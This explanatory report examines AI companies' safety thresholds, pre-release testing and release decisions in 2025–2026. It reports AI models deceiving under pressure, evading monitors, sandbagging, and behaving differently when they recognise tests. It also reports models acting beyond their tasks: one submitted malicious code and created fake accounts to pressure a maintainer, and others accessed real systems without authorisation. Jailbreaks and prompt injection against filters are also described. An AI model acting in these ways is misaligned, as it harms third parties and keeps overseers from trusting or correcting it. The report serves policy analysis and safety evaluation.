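If the company has underestimated the number of capable people by a factor of ten, the risk is back at 0.018 and the safeguards are no longer good enough. They would have to work in about 95% of attempts. An error of this size is quite possible, because a model improvement that raises the success rate may also raise the number of attackers by letting less skilled people make a serious attempt.

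The last row concerns what "90%" means. If the safeguards stop 90% of *requests*, an attacker who rephrases the request ten times has about a 65% chance of getting through at least once, assuming the tries are independent. The added risk is then 0.018 × 0.65, or about 0.012. A company that measures its safeguards per request but sets its threshold per attacker could believe it was well under the limit when it was over it.

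The biology company can measure some of these inputs by running trials to see how much the model helps and hiring people to attack the safeguards. It has much less evidence about how many people want to carry out a biological attack, since such attacks are very rare. The 0.01 limit is a value judgment that one extra attack a century is tolerable, rather than a scientific finding, and a company that sells the model is not well placed to make that judgment.

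The calculation is still useful before anyone trusts the result, because the company has to reveal its assumptions. A critic can then challenge the 200 people or the 90% instead of arguing about the word "meaningful". For this purpose, a range is better than a single figure. If reasonable estimates run from 0.0018 to 0.018, the company does not know whether it has met its limit.

### xAI's limit on lying

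xAI provides the best test of a numerical threshold, because it published a number and then released a model that exceeded it. In the framework of 20 August 2025, the company's condition for deploying a system was a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". xAI used this limit for the risk of losing control of a model, on the view that a tendency to deceive makes that risk worse.

MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems*, by MASK's creators, describes situations in which people expect honesty, such as professional communication and reporting statistics. The tester gives the model an incentive to lie, then asks about the same matter in a neutral setting to find out what it believes, and compares the answers. xAI counts an answer as a lie when the model has consistent beliefs and explicitly contradicts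 them. A model that lies on 400 of 1,000 questions has a dishonesty rate of 40%.

| Model | Reported dishonesty rate | Below the limit of 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67%, under a changed grading method | xAI had dropped the limit |

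Grok Code Fast 1 is a model for writing software. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 26 August, six days after the framework, and gives the score of 71.9%. Some people had access before that date, as xAI said in its launch announcement that it had quietly released the model the week before under the codename "sonic".

xAI's justification was that it intended the model for coding and did not expect wide use as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". It suggested that its safety training might be part of the cause, because that training teaches the model to answer every query without a clear harmful purpose. It also judged the overall risk low because the model was weaker than Grok 4 in the dangerous fields it had tested.

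Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts as an agent. This is convincing because a coding agent can edit files and run programs, so a false report that it has fixed a security flaw could do more damage than a false answer in a chat. xAI also weakened its own argument by acknowledging in the same card that people could use the model for general chat. And the framework contained no exception for coding models. If xAI thought the limit was unsuitable for them, it could have added an exception before the release and explained why, but it did not mention the limit in the card.

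#### The 49% score

xAI lists 0.49 as Grok 4.1 Thinking's *dishonesty* rate and defines honesty as one minus that figure, so the model's honesty rate was 51% and it passed. Gallagher instead gives it an "honesty rate of 49%", which would mean that it lied on up to 51% of the questions and exceeded the limit.

The model passed by one percentage point, but if the 1,000 questions are treated as a random sample, the margin of error is about three points either way. The true rate could be 47% or 52%. To be reasonably sure of staying below 50%, a company would need a score of about 47% or lower, and it could write that requirement into the rule. The rate had also risen from Grok 4's 43%, although xAI said in the card that honesty training reduced the model's lying.

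The rate also depends on the model's settings. Microsoft Azure's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue entry for another xAI model, lists a rate of 47% with reasoning on and 63% with it off. xAI's limit did not specify which mode counted. A customer could change one setting and push a compliant product over the limit.

xAI's other numerical limit, for biology and chemistry, had a similar gap. The company would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. When xAI tested the filter that screens such queries for Grok 4.1, the filter missed 3% of those on biology, but 20% when the testers added a prompt injection (text designed to override the model's instructions). A missed query isn't necessarily an answered one, because the model may still refuse. But the limit did not state whether it applied under attack, and that is when it matters most. xAI also built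 the set of queries for internal use, so outsiders could not repeat the measurement.

#### Was it the right number?

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects more fundamentally that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a model's goals conflict with human interests on a disastrous scale. A model could tell the truth in every MASK scenario and still sabotage its developer's computers. It could also lie for a user who asks for a misleading press release and be no danger to anyone. The limit of one in two has no obvious basis either, and it is lenient, since a model could lie under pressure 49% of the time and still meet it.

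xAI kept both limits in its framework of December 2025. In the version of June 2026 it removed them, along with every other numerical limit. The company now decides whether risks are acceptable by reference to risk tiers, whose levels it does not set out, and to "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

In the card for Grok 4.5, a later model, xAI reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67% and treats it as an indicator, not a pass mark. It changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying. This may well be an improvement, since playing a character is not dishonest. But xAI gives only the regraded score, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall from 49% came from the new grading rather than the model. The company also describes Grok 4.5's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry as "sub-threshold", but its framework no longer contains a number that would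 let anyone check this.

### Whether thresholds should be numerical

People who want numerical thresholds can point to how quickly xAI's breach came to light. Anyone with the framework and the model card could compare 71.9 with 50, but nobody outside Anthropic can make a similar check of "functionally substitute". Numbers also help a company's own staff. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports. Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. But under such pressure, a company is likely to interpret a vague word in favour of release. If the threshold is a number, an employee can point to it and ask why the company is ignoring it.

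The argument against numerical thresholds is that the science cannot yet support them. In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft says its qualitative thresholds give "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while the understanding of risk is still developing. Anthropic's experience supports this argument. In February 2026 it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A precise limit would not have improved the evidence, and it might have made people too confident in a guess.

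A company can observe costs and, with more difficulty, rates of progress, but not the yearly chance of a biological attack. Anthropic's current threshold for automating AI research includes figures for both cost and the rate of progress. One way to cross it is for models to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Another is for AI progress to run at twice its previous rate, plausibly because of automation.

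A number can therefore still trigger action even if, as the objection shows, it can't measure catastrophic risk exactly. A smoke alarm goes off at a set level of smoke so that someone goes to look, without calculating the chance that the house will burn down. A company can likewise keep its description of the capability it fears and add a test result at which it must presume that the model has that capability. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly calls for signatories to define "measurable" risk tiers.

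The biology company might write:

> We will treat a model as over our biological threshold if science graduates who use it with its safeguards off complete at least 1.5 times as many tasks in our published laboratory trial as graduates who use the internet but no AI. We will test every mode we offer and use the highest result. If the margin of error includes that ratio, we will treat the model as over the threshold. We may set this result aside only if outside biologists agree and we publish their reasons. We will apply any change to this rule only to models we have not yet tested.

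The figure of one and a half is invented, and the company would have to defend its choice. In the earlier example, where graduates improved from 20% to 30%, the model would be exactly at the limit, so the company would have to act. The rule also covers the gaps in xAI's limit by fixing the settings, dealing with a near miss, and stopping the company from changing the number after seeing the score. It would still fail if the laboratory tasks had little to do with making a weapon.

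## How to test a model against a threshold before release

The biology company's rule depends on a laboratory trial that must be run before the model goes on sale. The pledges call for testing before release but let the company decide most of the design, including how long the tests last and what result counts as a pass.

### What the pledges require

Under paragraph I of the Seoul Commitments, companies assess a model before deployment and, where appropriate, earlier. According to AGORA's copy of the text, the assessment should cover the model's capabilities, the context in which the company develops and deploys it, and how well the safeguards work. Companies also consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which can come from independent evaluators, the companies' home governments or other bodies those governments choose.

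The White House commitments are firmer about external testing and more specific about which dangers to test for. Companies promise internal and external red-teaming for every major public release within scope. They also agree to give significant attention to whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to develop, helps people find and exploit software flaws, can control physical systems, or can copy itself. The commitments also cover societal risks such as bias.

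Four practical questions remain open under both texts.

| Question | What the pledges specify | What a company could do without breaking them |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of the model? | Nothing | Test an early version, then keep training it |
| For how long? | No minimum | Give testers a few days |
| Who tests? | Seoul: outsiders "as appropriate"; White House: some outsiders | Choose its own evaluators and limit their access |
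| What counts as a pass? | Seoul: the company's own threshold; White House: nothing | Decide how to read the scores after seeing them |

Which version of a model is tested can change the result. In 2025 OpenAI ran its safety tests on GPT-5's reasoning model but did not repeat most of them on the "pro" setting, which uses extra computation to work on a problem in parallel, because it treated the first results as strong proxies for that setting. It made an exception for biology, where the model was already near the company's threshold and the extra computation could raise its score. That was a sensible priority, but neither pledge specifies when a new setting needs new tests.

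### The steps of a pre-release evaluation

Testers begin by choosing a threat, which means specifying who the attacker is, what they want to make, and what stops them today. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) assumes that a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon mainly lacks laboratory skill, especially the tacit knowledge that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down. OpenAI also worked through three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. If a company picks the wrong obstacle, it can miss the danger even if it carries out every later step well.

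The next step is to build a test of that obstacle whose answers the model can't have memorised. For one of OpenAI's tests, TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 procedures they had used in the laboratory. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several of its steps. They then wrote three questions about each procedure, describing a failed experiment and asking what had gone wrong.

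Testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called *elicitation*, by giving it tools, time, good prompts and repeated attempts. A model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is, so testers can use a "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse. They can also count each refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper estimate for that test. Someone with better tools or more time might still get more out of the model, so OpenAI describes its results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities".

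A model's score means little without a comparison to people. The quicker method is to give specialists the same questions and see whether the model beats them, which shows whether it knows what a specialist knows. The other is an uplift trial with novices, like the one in the biology company's rule, which shows whether they can make use of the model's knowledge. A threshold about novices requires an uplift trial, but a trial with people takes much longer and is hard to repeat for every new model.

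The testers then switch the safeguards on and attack them. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model passes a series of attacks only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Unlike a refusal rate per request, this accounts for an attacker who keeps trying. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes similar work by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. Its testers looked for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but they found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. A company should therefore expect to learn how much effort an attack takes, and should be suspicious of a finding that attacks are impossible.

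Finally, the company needs to leave a margin below the threshold for gains in capability after the test, because users will find better prompts and the company will build new products around the model. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and by 29 September it had added an appendix to the model's card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model.

Suppose graduates with the biology model complete 1.4 times as many tasks as those without it, just under the company's limit of 1.5. If better tools alone raised that ratio by 10% for its previous model, the company should expect about 1.54 within months. It should treat the model as over the threshold now. (These figures are invented.)

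### Biology tests for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's "High" biological threshold covers help to novices. The next threshold up, "Critical", covers help to experts in developing highly dangerous new threats, or a model that can complete the whole engineering cycle without people. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November for a newer model, uses the same division.

For the High threshold, OpenAI ran four tests and set a bar for each from the performance of human experts.

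| Test | Questions | Bar | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published procedures (ProtocolQA) | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

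The 80% bar is the score experts would get if their most common answer to each question counted. The other three bars are estimates of an 80th-percentile expert's score, based on groups of 36, 19 and 12 people. With groups this small, one or two unusually good scientists could move the bar by several points.

Astra exceeded three of the four bars, so OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. Whether it exceeded the bar on the tacit-knowledge test depends on how one counts refusals. The gap between 63.33% and 90% is 16 of the 60 questions, and Astra is unlikely to have known the answer to all of them. But if those 16 are left out, Astra gets 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the bar. Outsiders can do this check only because OpenAI published both scores. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) make the general point in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*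 that such documentation allows third-party review.

More seriously, OpenAI thinks two of the tests, on tacit knowledge and unpublished procedures, may be saturated, meaning they can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Of the other two, the model scored above the bar on one and below it on the other, and OpenAI does not say in the card how many bars a model must exceed. The four tests also involve answering questions, while the threshold is about what a novice can do. OpenAI draws on earlier laboratory trials with people to fill this gap, and says that further trials may change its conclusion.

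The evidence on the Critical threshold suggests the opposite. The table gives Astra's best result on each test, including results from a helpful-only version where OpenAI reported them.

| What the model had to predict | Bar | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
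| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria, and its host's DNA, will mutate (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra fell short of every bar, so OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical in biology. The data for at least three of the tests were unpublished, which makes memorised answers unlikely. But the bars are informed guesses. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts for three of them, and says the bars were difficult to set and that it expects to change them. It does not say whether it set them before seeing Astra's scores.

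All four tests also concern the design of proteins and viruses. OpenAI lists coming up with the idea, carrying out the operation and automating the laboratory among the obstacles for an expert attacker. A model might give dangerous help with any of these without doing well on the design tests. "Not Critical" is a reasonable reading of the results, but it is much less certain than "High".

### Outside testing

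SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested several pre-release versions of Astra, including a helpful-only one. The model scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen, which supports OpenAI's own result. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3%, down from 99%.

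Other outsiders tested different dangers, with different kinds of access.

| Tester | Access and set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular, a security company | Isolated computers without public internet | Solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges; GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 |
| Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI | Three days, two of them with high-volume access and visible reasoning | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task; GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 |
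| UK AISI | Simulated hacking tasks with no real network | Attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, or 2 of 500 when told not to use the internet |
| Four private red-teaming companies | Feedback on which safeguard had blocked each attempt | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity |

Private evaluators work for other developers too. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's capabilities report in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. These arrangements are voluntary, so the developer decides which versions evaluators see and when they must stop testing.

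A government institute has less reason to please the developer, but it still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. UK AISI has the longest public record. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. It tests them before and after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, and developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

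The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The American testers got past the Claude model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Both institutes cautioned that their time and resources had been limited.

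In November 2024, institutes from nine countries and the EU formed an international network. In its first joint exercise, members ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method affected the scores. Llama 3.1 was already public, so the exercise helped the institutes agree on methods but could not influence its release. Pairs of countries have also continued to cooperate. In 2026, UK AISI agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI.

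#### Tests that caused incidents

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the incident as serious, although it caused no real-world harm.

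UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that the institute has tightened internet access, begun to monitor tests as they run and reassessed their design, and that it can resume most of its work. Companies that rely on one outside tester should plan for such interruptions.

Anthropic had a similar problem with a private partner. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the partner had set up the test environment wrongly. One case from January was not discovered until August.

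### Short windows, weak effort and worn-out tests

Testers can easily miss an ability by stopping too early. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser without giving it any ideas of their own. It first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. A tester who stopped after a day would have found no working attack, and one who stopped after 30 hours could have dismissed the result because of the missing protections.

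Test results depend on the resources a model is given as well as the time. In the browser test, Astra could use the web and up to 64 helper agents. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The tests used different targets, so these results don't contradict each other. But OpenAI rated the model Critical in cybersecurity before releasing it with extra safeguards, and it would have had a much weaker case for that rating if it had relied on Irregular's tests alone.

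Old tests can also overstate or understate a model's ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in browser software, even at the lowest effort setting. OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated because the model had learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then remembered another and used that instead. OpenAI built a second version from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. This result supported the conclusion that Astra's hacking ability had improved, which the 100% score could not establish.

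A badly built test can leak information about its answer. In one protein test, OpenAI gave the model five candidates without saying that exactly one was correct. Some interim versions of the model inferred this from the phrase "single_true" in the name of a setting. Astra scored zero on the test anyway, and OpenAI is retiring it. Testers found the leak by reading the models' output, and a three-day evaluation may not leave enough time for that.

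### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it notices that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developer intends, for example by staying within the limits of its task.

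A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as usual, so the figure does not mean that its behaviour changed in 96% of cases. Anthropic has a measure that is closer to the effect on behaviour. It uses tools that read the model's internal states and asks a second model whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that this happened in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. This criticism is fair, because a reader of the system card can't tell whether to discount the good results slightly or ignore them.

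OpenAI tried to measure how test awareness affected Astra's results. It had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo, in a simulation, the last step of 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, or 53% fewer times for Astra. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had voiced this awareness, the reduction was about 57%. Voiced awareness therefore does not explain the improvement, though unvoiced awareness still might.

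Bad behaviour in a test is better evidence than good behaviour. A model that attacks a target because it knows the target is fake has arguably done nothing wrong, and UK AISI accepts that its results on Astra would be weaker evidence if Astra did this. But a model can also mistake a real target for a fake one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated, as it had when the targets were real people. The paper recommends that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model believes that nothing is real.

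Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised the test. Apollo found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Because of this and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

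A model that recognizes a test could also undermine measurements of its capability by deliberately doing badly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could do this without detection. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it does not show that Astra held back on the biology questions. But it makes a low score less reassuring. If the biology model does well in the laboratory trial, its developer can believe the result. If it does badly, the developer should check whether it also does worse than its predecessors on related tasks, which would be a reason to suspect the score.

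Most of these figures depend on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which is becoming less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Astra often writes shorter reasoning than its predecessor and has much more control over what it writes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. If the next model mentions tests in 50% of cases instead of 96%, it may have noticed fewer tests or only written less about them.

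## What to do when a model reaches a threshold

If the laboratory trial puts the biology company's model over the risk threshold, paragraph IV of the Seoul Commitments applies. The company may continue developing or deploying the model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can keep the risk below it, the company must not develop or deploy the model.

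In 2024 people understood this as a promise to stop. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes Yoshua Bengio welcoming the "companies' commitments to halt their models". The promise includes the word "develop", so as written, a company whose model is over the threshold should neither release it nor keep training it until the safeguards are good enough.

### Possible responses

A company has five main options, and it can combine them.

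| Response | What the biology company would do | Risk that remains | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards | Block dangerous questions and monitor users | Attackers find a way around them | GPT-6 Astra |
| Limit access | Offer the model only to vetted laboratories | A customer misuses it or leaks access | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Delay | Hold the release until a better filter is ready | Staff still use the model, and thieves could steal the weights | Anthropic's new models in November |
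| Cancel | Never release this version | The next version may have the same fault | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Stop training | Halt the training run | Earlier versions still exist | OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer |

The right choice depends on where the harm would come from. Holding back the release removes most of the risk that strangers will ask the model how to make a pathogen. It does little to stop someone from stealing the weights, or to stop the model from sabotaging the company's own computers, because the model is already running inside the company.

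Under OpenAI's safety framework, before deployment, a model at the "High" threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At "Critical", OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards. It can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

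At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety framework, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), they then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission. The board and the trust have to approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with competitors. The officer also makes judgement calls about what the policy means.

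In both companies, then, the executives responsible for the business also decide whether a model is safe enough to sell. Anthropic has some internal checks. It shares the unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. But neither company gives an outside evaluator the power to block a release.

### Four decisions in 2026

| Date | Model | Outcome | What decided it |
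|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Released with safeguards that critics consider inadequate | OpenAI's interpretation of its written rule |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Available only to selected organisations | A judgement outside the rule |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Released with extra safeguards | The rule required a response; OpenAI judged what was enough |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | A judgement, apparently outside the rule |

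Government pressure does not appear to have been the deciding factor in any of the four.

#### GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, was the first that OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

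In its defence, OpenAI said the framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only if a model also showed long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without people, and that it had no robust way to test for this ability. Two critics of the company, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

Even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, its interpretation makes the safeguard depend on an ability nobody can measure, so the safeguard may never apply. The cautious approach is to assume that the model has the ability until a test rules it out, as OpenAI did with Astra six months later. No independent body could settle the dispute before the release, so the company's own reading prevailed.

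#### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April, Anthropic held back its general release and gave access only to selected organisations. In the LessWrong discussion *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, one commenter argues that this pause mattered because the concerns behind it were specific and easy to understand.

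Anthropic's written thresholds did not require the restriction. The table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers known and novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, and the minor revision of 2 April did not add one.

The decision is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will accept a commercial cost for safety, but it is not evidence that the company follows its thresholds. Because there was no threshold, the policy also contained no condition for ending the restriction, so outsiders had no criterion for checking when a general release would be safe.

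#### GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the clearest case of a written threshold changing what a company did.

- **7 August:** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused some work and slowed the model down, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported.
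- **18 August:** OpenAI said it was tightening the isolation of its research systems, because an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal test. It had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).
- **1 September:** In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model.
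- **3 September:** It released Astra.

Only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release, and in that time OpenAI added safeguards for both internal use and customers. Inside the company, it encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored everything the model did, and required the model to pass an alignment test before staff could use it. For customers, it trained the model to be more cautious with users flagged as high-risk and monitored it for misalignment whenever it used tools. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) reports that the company limited the model's cyber abilities to defensive work and planned to open the more advanced functions in stages, through a programme for defenders. The monitoring added about 20% to the computing bill, according to Constantin.

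The framework required OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but set no numerical limit, and the company's leaders decided that the risk was low enough. The outside red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that OpenAI considered severe, which supported that decision. But when told to try, Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitoring, which was one of the main safeguards.

OpenAI was also rewriting its framework when it rated Astra Critical, and could easily have loosened the definition to avoid that rating. The announcement linked to the April 2025 framework, which suggests that the company judged Astra by the old rules.

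#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and stopping it from giving up too easily.

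None of the reported reasons for the cancellation is a threshold in OpenAI's framework. Pearl thinks the model was a faulty product and OpenAI deserves credit for not shipping it. That seems right, though the fault matters more in a line of models with Critical cyber abilities than in a weak chatbot. A model that can break into well-protected systems should ask for permission before it uses outside tools. A company's framework could bar the release of any model that scores worse than its predecessor on tests of this behavior. The cancellation delayed OpenAI only briefly, as it published a system card for GPT-6.2 in November.

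### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic used to have the firmest written promise of any leading company. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time.

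Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, splits the old promise into what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures on its own.

The difference between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendation for the industry is largest at the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, detailed records of its AI development, alignment tests and externally reviewed risk reports. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which developers should make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. The old policy required a company to stop if it could not provide the required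 safeguards, whereas the new one requires Anthropic to explain in a risk report why it thinks the benefits justify the risk.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the automated research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, states that Anthropic does not believe that model has met the threshold, but is uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. The current policy did not require Anthropic to pause because of the finding alone.

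#### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to the current policy contains three promises that depend on competitors. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the automated research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
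| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can contain the risk | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply in a close race with one careless competitor, because Anthropic would not have a clear lead and its competitors would not all be safe. A pause would also have the greatest drawbacks in this situation, which looks more likely than either of the two that the promises cover.

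In April Anthropic clarified that it could pause in any circumstances, and in its current policy it adds that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. But a company is always free to pause, so neither statement gives outsiders a commitment they could hold Anthropic to.

### Weaker safeguards if a competitor goes first

OpenAI introduced a competitor clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to find that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

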